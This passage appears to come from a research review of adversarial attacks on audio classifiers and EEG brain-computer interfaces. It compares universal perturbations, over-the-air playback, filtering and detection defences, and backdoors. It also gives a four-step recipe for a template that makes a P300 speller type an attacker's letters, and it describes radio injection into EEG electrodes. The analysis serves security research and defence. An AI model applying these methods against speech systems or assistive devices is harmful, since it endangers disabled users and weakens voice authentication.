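max(0, |FFT(x + v)| − 2·|FFT(x)|)

It is zero as long as the perturbed recording is at most twice as strong as the original at that frequency. For the last 20%, the penalty uses decibels:

max(0, 20 · log₁₀( |FFT(x + v)| / (2·|FFT(x)|) ))

The change matters most at frequencies where the original recording is weak. Suppose a clip has strength 100 at one frequency and 0.1 at another, and the perturbation raises these to 210 and 1.2. The first penalty is 10 at the strong frequency and 1 at the weak one, so the search mostly corrects the strong one. In decibels, the penalties are 0.4 and 15.6. The second stage therefore removes faint high-frequency components that the first would mostly leave in place and that a filter or spectrum plot could expose.

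### Success at different starting times

Coda and colleagues' white-box attack changed more than 20% of the originally correct labels on speech at signal-to-perturbation ratios below 14 dB. On the device recordings, it succeeded at least 35% of the time at every ratio they tested.

They then fixed the ratio at 10 dB and varied where in the loop the recording began. They also tested a version trained without shifts. The table gives success rates on speech, in per cent. The second network has the same architecture and training data as the first, but the attacker does not know its weights.

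| Network attacked | Trained with shifts, any start | Trained without shifts, aligned | Trained without shifts, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 30–37 | 35 | under 15 |
| Second network | 15–20 | 13 | under 8 |

Training over shifts barely reduced the success rate. The shift-trained perturbation did about as well at every start time as the version trained without shifts did with perfect timing. The misaligned version also serves as a rough control for loudness. It had the same power but succeeded less than half as often, so most of the shift-trained perturbation's effect came from its shape.

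On the device recordings, the shift-trained perturbation succeeded 70–73% of the time at every start time, against both networks. The version trained without shifts again succeeded less often when misaligned, which is slightly surprising because Coda and colleagues cut these inputs at random from longer recordings. By the argument given for modulated radio signals, a delay should therefore barely reduce success. But that argument also requires the classifier to give a perturbed input the same label after a shift, and this network may not, because even a small delay changes the real and imaginary parts of a spectrogram.

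FGSM did better than the loop, especially when the perturbation was weak, but it needs each recording in advance. Judging by the UCR results, a well-tuned PGD attack would probably have beaten the loop by more than FGSM did.

### Filtering out high frequencies

A defender can remove high frequencies from every recording and train the classifier on the filtered data. Coda and colleagues tested this defence with a range of cutoffs. They first set the strength of each attack so that all the attacks succeeded about equally often when the filter removed nothing. On speech, this success rate was about 40%.

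The looped perturbation succeeded on at least 32% of the speech clips at every cutoff. At cutoffs of 500 Hz and below, success rates fell under 20% for FGSM, the universal attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and a looped perturbation trained without the spectral penalty. The two looped versions differ only in the penalty, so the penalty must account for the resistance to filtering. On the device recordings, the looped perturbation with the penalty stayed near 82%, while FGSM and the Moosavi-Dezfooli attack fell from 70% to below 40%.

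These comparisons match the attacks on success rate rather than power. If FGSM needed less power to reach 40%, its perturbation was already fainter than the looped one before the filter weakened it further. Coda and colleagues also computed every attack on an unfiltered network, so the test covers only attackers who don't expect a filter, whereas the attacker in the radar study did. A 500 Hz cutoff would be extreme for a speech system because it removes most of the sound that distinguishes consonants.

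### Detecting the attack by altering the recording

Another defence changes each recording slightly and compares the classifier's outputs before and after. If the outputs differ by more than a threshold, the system flags the recording as attacked, on the theory that adversarial perturbations are more fragile than ordinary speech. Coda and colleagues tried MP3 compression, rounding to 8 bits, halving and then restoring the sampling rate, and adding Gaussian noise.

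The scores below are areas under the detection curve for attacks at 10 dB. Each is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording changes the output more than a randomly chosen clean one does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection. "Older universal" is the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Alteration | Speech: loop | Speech: older universal | Speech: FGSM | Devices: loop | Devices: older universal | Devices: FGSM |
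|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 8-bit rounding | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Halved sampling rate | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Added noise | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

This method could barely detect the loop. On speech, this may be partly because the loop fooled the classifier on only about a third of the clips at 10 dB, and a perturbation with no effect would score about 0.5. That doesn't explain the result on the device recordings, where the loop succeeded more than 70% of the time and was just as hard to detect.

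Closely matching the data's spectrum made the speech perturbations less effective when Coda and colleagues tried them on Deep Speech, a system that transcribes speech into text. At 5 dB, the full attack spoiled 50.5% of the transcriptions that had been correct, hardly more than the 48.3% that Gaussian noise spoiled. A version trained only with the first penalty spoiled 73.6%. The second stage of training evidently removed components that did much of the damage, although the loss of effectiveness could be different against the original classifier, since neither version was computed on Deep Speech.

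### Playing perturbations through loudspeakers

All of these results come from adding signals in software. When a perturbation is played over the air, the loudspeaker and microphone distort it, the room adds echoes, and other sounds mask it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvPulse*, tested a universal attack under these conditions, with speech coming from one source and the perturbation from another.

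Their perturbations last half a second and aim at a chosen label. They attacked one network that recognises ten commands and another that recognises ten speakers, using a separate perturbation for each pair of true and target classes. This makes the attack class-specific, so an attacker who wants to turn "yes" into "no" has to expect "yes". An attack succeeds when the network returns the target label.

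The search averages over random delays, as in the digital attacks, and also simulates playback. At each step it

1. removes frequencies below 50 Hz and above 8,000 Hz, which the equipment may not reproduce well,
2. applies one of 218 measured room impulse responses, each a record of how a particular room echoes a short click, and
3. adds one of 92 recordings of background noise.

A further penalty keeps the perturbation close to a recording of birdsong, which also resembles a phone notification. People can hear the sound but may not suspect an attack.

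| Place | Perturbation source | Loudness (dB) | Background (dB) | Speaker recognition | Command recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, first layout | 2.7 m away | 50–55 | 41.0 | 82.7% | 91.1% |
| Office, second layout | 2.6 m away | 50–55 | 41.0 | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Apartment | 2.7 m away | 50–55 | 38.8 | 92.9% | 86.7% |
| Car, engine off | Car speakers | 55–60 | 35.9 | 96% | 100% |
| Car, idling | Car speakers | 55–60 | 42.8 | 96% | 98% |
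| Car, moving | Car speakers | 55–60 | 64.7 | 74% | 78% |

Speech was at about 60 dB. In software, the two attacks had succeeded 96.9% and 96.8% of the time, so success was about 7 percentage points lower on average in real rooms. The rates are less precise than the number of trials suggests, because each indoor rate for a network comes from 225 recordings of only 15 different utterances, each repeated 15 times with different delays. A rate from the car comes from five utterances.

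For most of these tests, a loudspeaker played the victim's speech. In a separate test, four people spoke commands into a phone while a laptop, or a loudspeaker one metre away, played the perturbation. The attack failed in only 3 of 240 trials. Li and colleagues then varied the loudness with one of these people, whose voice reached the phone at 60–62 dB:

| Loudness of perturbation | Approximate level below the voice | Success in 50 trials |
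|---|---|---|
| 45 dB | 16 dB | 64% |
| 50 dB | 11 dB | 94% |
| 55 dB | 6 dB | 100% |
| 60 dB | 1 dB | 100% |

The physical attack by Li and colleagues, at about 11 dB below the voice, succeeded far more often than the digital loop of Coda and colleagues did at 10 dB. However, Li and colleagues could fit each perturbation to a single command, while Coda and colleagues needed one signal for all ten and kept its spectrum close to that of speech. The loudness figures are also not quite comparable, because a sound meter and an average over a whole clip give different levels for a half-second chirp.

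The attack may succeed partly because the perturbation contains acoustic features that the network uses to recognise the target word. Li and colleagues expect their search to find general acoustic features of the target class. Playing an ordinary recording of the target word at the same loudness as the perturbation would show how much the optimisation adds.

Fakih, Kanj and colleagues (2023) attacked keyword classifiers with a single perturbation for all words in *AudioFool*. They restricted the search to a short repeating pattern whose component waves all have zero phase, rather than averaging over delays, and chose its length to tolerate delays of about 30 milliseconds, the time sound takes to travel 10 metres. At 8,000 measurements per second, sound travels about 4 cm between measurements. A delay of one measurement shifts a 500 Hz wave by only a sixteenth of a cycle, so small timing errors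 matter much less than they do for the radar.

In software, the restriction raised the share of changed labels from 73% to 95.7% on a convolutional network that takes raw audio, but lowered it from 74% to 53% on a network that first extracts spectral features. For a physical test, Fakih and colleagues played commands from a laptop and the perturbation from separate speakers, and recorded both on a tablet in a quiet residential area and a busy university space. At signal-to-perturbation ratios between 4 and 15 dB, the restriction raised the share of changed labels by up to 12.7 percentage points. The researchers do not state the distances between the devices.

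### One loudspeaker or two

Many physical audio tests avoid the timing problem by mixing the speech and the perturbation in advance and playing the result through one loudspeaker. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) repeats a one-second universal perturbation to cover a recording of any length, but according to Li and colleagues, it too mixes the speech and the perturbation before playback.

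Instance-specific attacks have to work this way. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes such an attack on speech-to-text systems. When a loudspeaker played 100 altered utterances to smartphones in a room, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) was 78.23%. Unaltered utterances played the same way had an error rate of 7.45%, so playback alone accounts for little of the error. The test did not cover perturbations that have to mix with a live voice.

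Some tests of PGD also use mild conditions. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) played PGD attacks against speaker-recognition models in a soundproof studio, with the loudspeaker 0.3 metres from the microphone. Playback can still weaken an attack. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes one against speaker verification that succeeded 98% of the time in software and 50% over the air.

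An attacker may play the perturbation from a separate source because voice-login systems often ask for a fresh phrase and check whether the voice comes from a recording. In *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) therefore had the attacker speak the phrase live while a device played a universal perturbation, so that the system would accept the attacker as someone else. The perturbation had to leave the words recognisable because the system also checks them. *DUAP* (2026) instead uses one universal perturbation both to make a system identify a chosen speaker and to disrupt its transcription.

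*GhostPrefix* (2026) proposes a short universal sound that plays before the speech begins, so it does not overlap the speech or need to be aligned with the words. The target must be a system that processes the sound and the speech as one recording. Because the sound is not superimposed on the speech, a signal-to-perturbation ratio does not describe the attack's size in the same way.

### The cost of surviving distortion

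A perturbation trained to survive distortion has to meet more constraints, so it should do slightly worse when there is no distortion. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured this difference on images. They compared a standard universal perturbation with two trained to survive random combinations of rotation, shifting, shearing, scaling and changes in brightness and contrast. All three had the same ℓ2 budget. The table gives the percentage of labels changed. The "distorted" columns are averages over random distortions.

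| Perturbation | Photographs, undistorted | Photographs, distorted | Small images, undistorted | Small images, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5 | 13.6 | 96.2 | 16.2 |
| Average over random distortions | 85.6 | 64.8 | 89.3 | 61.2 |
| Xu and Singh's method | 91.3 | 75.3 | 93.7 | 76.4 |

With their method, robustness brought a loss of 4.2 percentage points on photographs and 2.5 on small images, and a gain of about 60 points under distortion. Simple averaging lost more and gained less. The loop of Coda and colleagues showed no visible loss, but it only had to work despite delays.

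Xu and Singh's method keeps working on a batch of images until the perturbation succeeds under a large enough share of distortions. To estimate that share to within ψ, with a probability of error of at most φ, it draws

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

random distortions. With both values at 0.05, n is 738. A run took 118 minutes on average, compared with 32 for simple averaging.

These tests distorted only the perturbation, as happens when it has its own loudspeaker. When Xu and Singh distorted the image and the standard perturbation together, as happens when one loudspeaker plays a finished mixture, the attack still succeeded on 75.6% of the photographs. The distortion alone caused some of those errors, but the difference from 13.6% suggests that tests with a single loudspeaker can make an attack look much more robust than it would be against a live voice.

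Their one physical test was a radio attack on a channel-predicting network like the one that Liu and colleagues attacked. They simulated detection delays and differences in carrier frequency between the two radios when searching for the robust perturbation. After transmission, that perturbation lowered the median quality of the predictions by 4.06 dB. A standard universal perturbation lowered it by 1.91 dB, about as much as Gaussian noise (1.84 dB).

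## Brain-computer interfaces: the perturbation must start before the input is complete

A brain-computer interface lets a person operate a speller, a wheelchair or another device through brain activity. Most use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the faint voltages that electrodes pick up on the scalp. Software cuts the recording into trials, each covering a second or two after an event such as a flash on a screen. Each trial is a table of numbers with one row per electrode and one column per moment, and the classifier gives the whole table a single label.

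PGD and FGSM also work on the whole trial. They compute the perturbation δₜ at moment t from all T columns:

δₜ = gₜ(x₁, …, x_T)

Even the opening value δ₁ depends on the final measurement x_T, and by the time the attacker has x_T, it is too late to add δ₁. A signal that someone adds to live EEG has to be causal, which means that it can depend only on earlier measurements:

δₜ = gₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A universal perturbation always satisfies this condition, because δₜ is the same in every trial. An attacker could also watch the start of a trial and adapt the rest of the perturbation to it. With the same budget, the best such attack does at least as well as the best universal perturbation and no better than the best instance-specific one.

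The first attack on neural networks for EEG needed the complete trial before it could compute a perturbation, so it was not causal. In that attack, Zhang and Wu (2019) computed a separate perturbation for each stored trial (*On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*). Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019) objected that a real attacker would finish the computation after the trial had ended, and built universal perturbations instead (*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a review from the same laboratory, rates EEG attacks on causality and on three other practical demands: whether the attacker needs a new perturbation for each trial, a different waveform for each electrode, or exact timing.

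Causality constrains attackers who can only add to the signal, but an attacker who controls the data link can avoid this limit. Zhang and Wu imagined a "jamming module" in the headset's transmitter or in the receiver. If it controlled the link, such a module could hold back a trial until it is complete, run FGSM and pass on the altered version. For a one-second trial, that would add a little over a second of delay. Someone steering a wheelchair would probably notice, but someone spelling who already waits ten seconds or more for each letter might not.

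Faster computation does not help those attackers, because they do not yet have the rest of the trial. *Generative Perturbation Network for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) trains a network that can produce either universal or signal-specific perturbations, and reports much shorter generation times for the signal-specific ones. The shorter times would be useful only to an attacker who can delay the data.

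### One gradient step flips nearly every label

Zhang and Wu and Liu and colleagues used the same three public datasets:

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | People | Electrodes | Trial length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | Whether the image that just flashed was the person's target | 8 | 32 | 1 s |
| Error-related negativity | Whether the person just saw good or bad feedback | 26 | 56 | 1.3 s |
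| Motor imagery | Whether the person imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue | 9 | 22 | 2 s |

The P300 is a rise in voltage about 250 to 500 milliseconds after a rare event the person was waiting for. Error-related negativity is a response to feedback that something went wrong. Zhang and Wu used 16 of the 26 people in the error-related negativity dataset.

Both groups attacked three convolutional networks: EEGNet, which has only about 1,000 weights; the larger DeepCNN; and ShallowCNN, which is designed to measure power in frequency bands. They trained each network on data from the person whose EEG it would later classify and, separately, on data from all the other subjects.

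Zhang and Wu used FGSM rather than PGD, and computed the attack from the network's predicted label because a real attacker would not know the true one. They set ε to 0.1 on the P300 and error-related data and 0.05 on motor imagery, where the networks were more sensitive to noise. The perturbations were about 20 dB below the signal on the first two datasets and 25.5 dB below on the third. Random noise of ±ε lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points.

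The attack lowered EEGNet's accuracy on P300 trials from 81.7% to 19.5%. Flipping every predicted label would leave 18.3%, because it would also correct the network's earlier mistakes, so the 19.5% is not the share of trials that withstood the attack. On the error-related data, when the networks had not trained on the person, DeepCNN fell from 67.19% to 32.81% and ShallowCNN from 67.54% to 32.46%, exactly the accuracies that flipping every label would leave. The simplest explanation is that one step flipped every label on these two networks, in which case PGD could not have done better.

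For EEGNet models trained and tested on the same person, accuracy on four-class motor imagery fell from 67.1% to 15.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

### A universal perturbation pushes the trials into one class

Liu and colleagues call their method total loss minimisation. It treats the universal perturbation v as the unknown and minimises the average log-probability that the network gives to its original labels:

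minimise  (1/N) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + v)  subject to  ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

This is the gradient approach from the first section with the sign reversed. After every pass, Liu and colleagues count how many labels v changes on a separate set of trials, and they keep the version of v that changes the most labels. They do not cap each trial's loss. They compared this method with the summing algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which uses DeepFool.

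The table gives balanced accuracy, in per cent, with ε = 0.2 and networks trained on the same person's data. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct labels within each class, averaged over the classes, so a network that always gives the same label scores 50% with two classes and 25% with four. The last column gives results for a total-loss perturbation with the same waveform on every electrode.

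| Dataset | Network | No attack | Random noise | DeepFool-based | Total loss | Total loss, one waveform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 79 | 79 | 51 | 50 | 66 |
| P300 | DeepCNN | 78 | 78 | 51 | 50 | 72 |
| P300 | ShallowCNN | 75 | 74 | 62 | 51 | 72 |
| Error-related | EEGNet | 73 | 64 | 51 | 50 | 58 |
| Error-related | DeepCNN | 65 | 65 | 55 | 52 | 59 |
| Error-related | ShallowCNN | 68 | 67 | 57 | 53 | 61 |
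| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 61 | 48 | 29 | 25 | 37 |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 50 | 47 | 35 | 26 | 51 |
| Motor imagery | ShallowCNN | 74 | 68 | 29 | 25 | 74 |

Total loss minimisation brought every network to within 3 points of the score it would get by always giving the same label. On the UCR archive, a collapse into one class was only inferred from accuracies, but here Liu and colleagues counted the labels that EEGNet returned. On the two-class datasets, most trials ended up in the rarer class. Pushing trials into that class changes the most labels, as in the first section's example with unequal classes.

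Accuracy fell quickly as the amplitude ε grew and in most cases levelled off by 0.2. The collapse also explains this plateau, because once the classifier gives every trial the same label, a stronger perturbation in the same direction doesn't change its predictions.

Total loss minimisation did better than the DeepFool-based method in all nine rows, most clearly on ShallowCNN with P300 trials. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because it optimises over all trials together, while the DeepFool-based method handles them one by one and can get stuck. Total loss minimisation may also have benefited from a longer search, since it could run for 500 passes, while the DeepFool-based search stopped after ten passes or once it had changed 80% of the labels.

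Liu and colleagues also conclude that their perturbations were weaker than the DeepFool-based ones. On P300 trials, this holds only for the versions with a penalty on size. With an ℓ2 penalty, the signal-to-perturbation ratio averaged 20.6 dB across the three networks, against 17.3 dB for the DeepFool-based method. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values gave 17.8 dB. Without a penalty, the ratio was 14.7 dB, so the perturbation was stronger than the DeepFool-based one. The ℓ2 penalty made the attack only slightly less effective, as average accuracy was 17.9% with it and 17.2% without.

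On motor imagery, some of the loss in accuracy came from amplitude alone. Random noise with the same amplitude limit lowered EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 61% to 48%, more than a third of the drop that the universal perturbation caused.

### How the choice of measure reverses the ranking

Both studies tested EEGNet on P300 trials from people it had not trained on. Depending on the measure, either attack can look stronger:

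| Measure | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Universal, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68–70% | 31% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63% | 38% | 50% |
| Labels changed (inferred) | 0% | nearly 100% | about 66% |

The universal perturbation lowered accuracy more than FGSM did. One image in six was the target, so a network that labels every trial a target is right about 17% of the time. FGSM flipped nearly every label, which corrected the 30% of trials that the network had misclassified. The universal perturbation could change only the 66% of trials that EEGNet had labelled non-target. An attacker who wants the device to do the opposite of what the user intends would prefer FGSM, if it could run in time.

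Comparing amplitude limits also makes the universal perturbation look larger than it was. Its limit was twice FGSM's, but the version with the ℓ2 penalty had about the same power as FGSM's perturbation on P300 trials, 20 to 21 dB below the signal, because it stays under the limit at most moments. In the radar study, the universal perturbation needed roughly ten times the amplitude of PGD for similar success. The EEG result does not show that a universal perturbation needs no extra power, because FGSM's effect rose steeply at small ε and then levelled off, so 0.1 may have been more than it needed.

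An attacker who wants one label benefits from the collapse. Liu and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for each class, and between 83% and 100% of trials received the target label, depending on the class and network. For EEGNet, the share was at least 95% for every class. These shares include trials that would have received the label anyway, about a quarter of trials on motor imagery. In the radio experiments with 24 modulations, fixed perturbations pushed signals towards the same few labels whatever the target was. With two or four classes, an attacker seems able to force any of them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair that interprets every command as "forward".

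### One waveform for all electrodes, and a patch placed anywhere

The perturbations so far have a separate waveform for each of the electrodes, of which the P300 data has 32. Interference from a single transmitter would reach all the electrodes with similar waveforms, so a perturbation with one shared waveform is closer to what an attacker could deliver, but it was much weaker. On motor imagery, it had no effect on DeepCNN or ShallowCNN when they were trained and tested on the same person. When they were trained on other people, it lowered balanced accuracy from 47% to 33% for DeepCNN and from 47% to 38% for ShallowCNN.

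The way these networks combine electrodes offers an explanation. An early layer typically computes weighted sums of the electrode voltages,

s(t) = Σ_c a_c · x_c(t)

Adding the same waveform u(t) to every electrode changes this sum by u(t) · Σ a_c. If the weights add up to zero, the waveform cancels completely. Training a network to tell left-hand from right-hand movement is likely to produce such weights, because the task depends on the difference between the two sides of the head. The motor-imagery results for ShallowCNN trained on the same person fit this explanation. Random noise, which differs between electrodes, lowered its balanced accuracy from 74% to 68%, while the optimised shared waveform left it at 74%. The shared waveform did some damage to the networks trained on other people, perhaps because their weights cancelled it less completely.

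A defender can guarantee the cancellation by subtracting the average of all electrodes from each electrode's signal at every moment. This step is routine in EEG processing and removes any waveform that is identical on every electrode.

The universal perturbations in the table also have to start when the trial starts. Liu and colleagues therefore tried smaller patches that cover only some of the electrodes and part of the trial. They placed each patch at random positions during the search, as the radar and speech attacks do with random delays, and then tested it at 30 random positions in each trial. The patches generally still forced the chosen label, but less often when they were shorter or covered fewer electrodes.

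Instance-specific attacks can perturb much less of the trial because they choose the best places to change in each one. In *SAGA*, Feng, Wang and Ding used a sparse PGD-based attack that changed only 5% of the electrodes and time steps and lowered accuracy by 77.02% on average. Finding those places requires the complete trial.

### Attacking a network the attacker has not seen

Liu and colleagues also used perturbations computed on one network to attack another trained on the same data. On P300 trials from people outside the training set, a universal perturbation from any of the three networks lowered the balanced accuracy of the other two to 50–51%, as low as when the attacker knew the target network.

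In Zhang and Wu's corresponding test, FGSM reduced balanced accuracy to 45–53%, compared with 37–38% when it had access to the right network. FGSM therefore lost most of its advantage in balanced accuracy when the attacker had to guess the architecture, although the amplitude limits again differed by a factor of two.

Transfer was less reliable when the networks were trained on a single person's data. A universal perturbation made for EEGNet only lowered ShallowCNN's balanced accuracy on the error-related data from 68% to 66%. Both studies attribute the difference between networks to the frequencies in the perturbations. Those for EEGNet and DeepCNN concentrate their power at a few cycles per second, while those for ShallowCNN spread it over many frequencies.

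Liu and colleagues then tried the perturbations on older classifiers, which filter the electrode signals and apply logistic regression. The table gives the accuracy of these classifiers in per cent, as a range across perturbations from the three networks.

| Data | No attack | Noise, ε = 0.1 | Universal, ε = 0.1 | Noise, ε = 0.2 | Universal, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 73 | 75 | 48–66 | 74 | 30–57 |
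| Error-related | 67 | 66 | 64–65 | 67 | 62–64 |
| Motor imagery | 58 | 42 | 28–32 | 27 | 26–30 |

On motor imagery, the shape of the universal perturbations accounted for 10 to 14 points of the drop in accuracy at an amplitude of 0.1. At 0.2, random noise lowered accuracy just as much as the perturbations did, so their shape no longer mattered.

An attacker without the training data has to build a substitute model. Zhang and Wu simulated someone who buys the device, records their own EEG and trains a network on the labels the device returns. With an EEGNet substitute, FGSM lowered the accuracy of an EEGNet device on P300 trials from 75.7% to 39.6%. With either of the other two architectures as the substitute, accuracy stayed above 52%. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) concerns devices built on shared components, where attacks transfer from publicly available EEG encoders to private models without querying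 them.

### Making a speller type the attacker's letters

A speller lets people who cannot move or speak, such as some patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, write by looking at letters on a screen. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020), Zhang, Wu and colleagues attacked two kinds of speller, neither of which uses a neural network.

The P300 speller shows 36 characters in a six-by-six grid. The rows and columns flash one at a time, 175 milliseconds apart, while the user watches one character. When that character's row or column flashes, the user's brain produces a response called a P300. The speller estimates the probability that each flash caused a P300, combines the estimates over several rounds, and types the character where the most likely row and column meet.

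The attacker only needs one template that makes the EEG after an irrelevant flash look like a P300. Zhang and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. For every non-target trial in the training data, compute the gradient of the loss for the label "target" and scale it to length 1.
2. Add up these gradients.
3. Keep only frequencies between 0.1 and 15 Hz, and only the first 350 milliseconds.
4. Scale the waveform on each electrode to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5.

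(The published formula lacks the minus sign needed to move towards the target class.) Scaling the gradients prevents a few trials from dominating the sum, as in Sadeghi and Larsson's principal-component method for radio. The gradients are also less likely to cancel here, because every trial comes from the same class and is pushed towards the same target class.

The template is the same for all 36 characters, so the attacker selects a character only by timing. To type Z, the attacker adds the template after each flash of Z's row or column. The user's real P300 remains in the recording, so the false one must receive a higher classifier score.

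The table gives results for two people, with 100 test characters each. The last two columns are averages over all 36 possible attacker characters.

| Person | Rounds | Time per character | User's character, no attack | User's character, under attack | Attacker's character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10.5 s | 64% | 7.2% | 82.5% |
| A | 10 | 21 s | 85% | 4.9% | 90.0% |
| A | 15 | 31.5 s | 91% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
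| B | 5 | 10.5 s | 79% | 10.7% | 71.3% |
| B | 10 | 21 s | 91% | 6.1% | 86.0% |
| B | 15 | 31.5 s | 93% | 4.9% | 90.7% |

The template was about 21 dB below person A's EEG and 25 dB below person B's while it was present. It covered a third of each round, so averaged over the whole recording it was another 5 dB lower. Gaussian noise of equal energy had almost no effect.

Extra rounds made both the user's spelling and the attack more reliable. Over 15 rounds, a consistent push towards "target" adds up to 15 times its size, while random variation in the EEG grows only by a factor of about √15, or 4. Averaging trials before classification, as some P300 systems do, would have a similar effect. With ten trials, averaging cuts the power of unrelated brain activity to a tenth but leaves a well-timed template unchanged, making it 10 dB stronger relative to that activity.

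When Zhang and colleagues delayed the template, the attacker's success fell rapidly and the speller again produced the user's intended characters. A delay of 175 milliseconds would line the template up with the wrong flashes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding the flash times could help protect P300 spellers, although an attacker who can see the screen would still know them.

### A speller that tolerates delays

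The second speller shows 40 characters flickering at once, each at its own rate between 8 and 15.8 Hz. Watching a flickering character produces a matching rhythm in the EEG, known as a steady-state visual evoked potential. For each rate f, the speller finds the mix of electrode signals that correlates best with sine and cosine waves at f and its multiples. It then types the character whose rate gives the highest correlation.

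Zhang and colleagues used gradient descent on 40 trials to compute one template for each person and character, stopping when the template reached about 25 dB below the signal. They tested the templates on 200 other trials from each of the eight people, out of 35, for whom the speller worked best. On average, the user's accuracy fell from 87% to 22%, and the speller typed the attacker's character in 80% of trials. For three people, it typed that character in practically every trial. For one person, the attack succeeded in only 17% of trials, and the user's accuracy remained at 78%.

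Plain sine waves of similar power, at a randomly chosen flicker rate, also lowered the user's accuracy, to 68% on average. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from adding a sine wave at the right frequency. The published table does not include how often a plain sine wave made the speller type the corresponding character, which would separate the sine wave's effect from that of the rest of the attack.

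These templates were fairly robust to delays. The speller's reference waves explain why. Delaying a sine wave by a phase φ gives

sin(2πft − φ) = cos φ · sin(2πft) − sin φ · cos(2πft)

which is still a combination of the sine and cosine at the same frequency. The speller accepts any such combination, so the delay hardly changes the correlation. In the P300 speller, by contrast, the time since the flash is the information that identifies the letter.

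### Filtering the signal instead of adding to it

An attacker who controls the data link does not have to add anything. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, attack with a filter. A universal spatial filter is a fixed matrix W that mixes the electrodes in the same way at every moment, so that a trial X becomes

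X′ = W · X

Each column of the filtered signal depends only on the same column of the original, so the attacker can filter the measurements as they arrive, without waiting for the trial to end or knowing when it began.

A filter can also do something that a fixed added signal cannot. In the linear example from the first section, no universal perturbation could flip more than ten of the twenty labels. Suppose the four measurements there are four electrodes at one moment, with weights w = (1, −1, 1, −1). The filter

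W = I − 2 · w·wᵀ / ‖w‖²

reverses the part of the signal that lies along w and leaves the rest alone. A score of +0.8 becomes −0.8 and a score of −0.8 becomes +0.8, so one fixed filter flips all twenty labels. The change is small if only a small part of the signal's power lies along w. Neural networks are not linear, but the example shows that the limit on universal perturbations comes partly from adding the same signal to every input. The price is access, because a transmitter near the user's head can add a signal but cannot replace the one already there.

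Backdoor attacks require earlier access, because the attacker must alter the training data. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, the attacker adds trials that contain a train of narrow pulses. The trained model then gives the attacker's chosen label to any later trial that contains the pulses, which don't need to be aligned with the trial.

### Defences

Research on EEG defences has mostly used methods from image recognition. Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, evaluated five forms of adversarial training on three EEG datasets and three classifiers. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on PGD examples may also protect against their universal perturbations. The radar results give some reason for caution about this protection if the training perturbations have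 a lower amplitude than the universal attack.

*Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) looks for signs of an attack in the trial itself. It covers FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (which uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation) and an attack transferred from another model. The first three need the complete trial, so detecting them would mainly protect against someone who controls the data link. A detector for attacks on live EEG would also have to recognise universal perturbations. Because these repeat, they could be easier to detect over time, though a single trial might be hard to flag if the perturbation resembles a natural response such as the P300.

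### Getting a signal through the electrodes

Zhang and Wu, Liu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all added their perturbations to stored recordings in software. On a real head, the attacker could not set each electrode's voltage independently, because skin and skull conduct electricity and a current at one point spreads to its neighbours. In a simple linear model, the perturbation at the electrodes is

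v(t) = A · s(t)

where s(t) contains the attacker's sources and A describes how strongly each source reaches each electrode. With a single source that reaches all electrodes equally, v(t) is the shared waveform, which did less damage than a separate waveform for each electrode.

In *Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022), Wang, Quintanilla and colleagues modelled how signals spread over the scalp and required the perturbations to look natural. Their attacks on EEGNet succeeded more than 50% of the time. The spatial constraint therefore does not rule out an attack, but this success rate comes from a model of the scalp, not from delivering perturbations to a person.

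Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, sent signals into real electrodes on a watermelon, whose surface conducts somewhat like a scalp. An antenna 1.04 metres away broadcast a 573 MHz radio wave whose strength followed a slow signal, such as a 10 Hz sine wave. Because the EEG device's amplifier is not perfectly linear, it recovered the slow signal from the radio wave, and the device recorded it as if it were brain activity.

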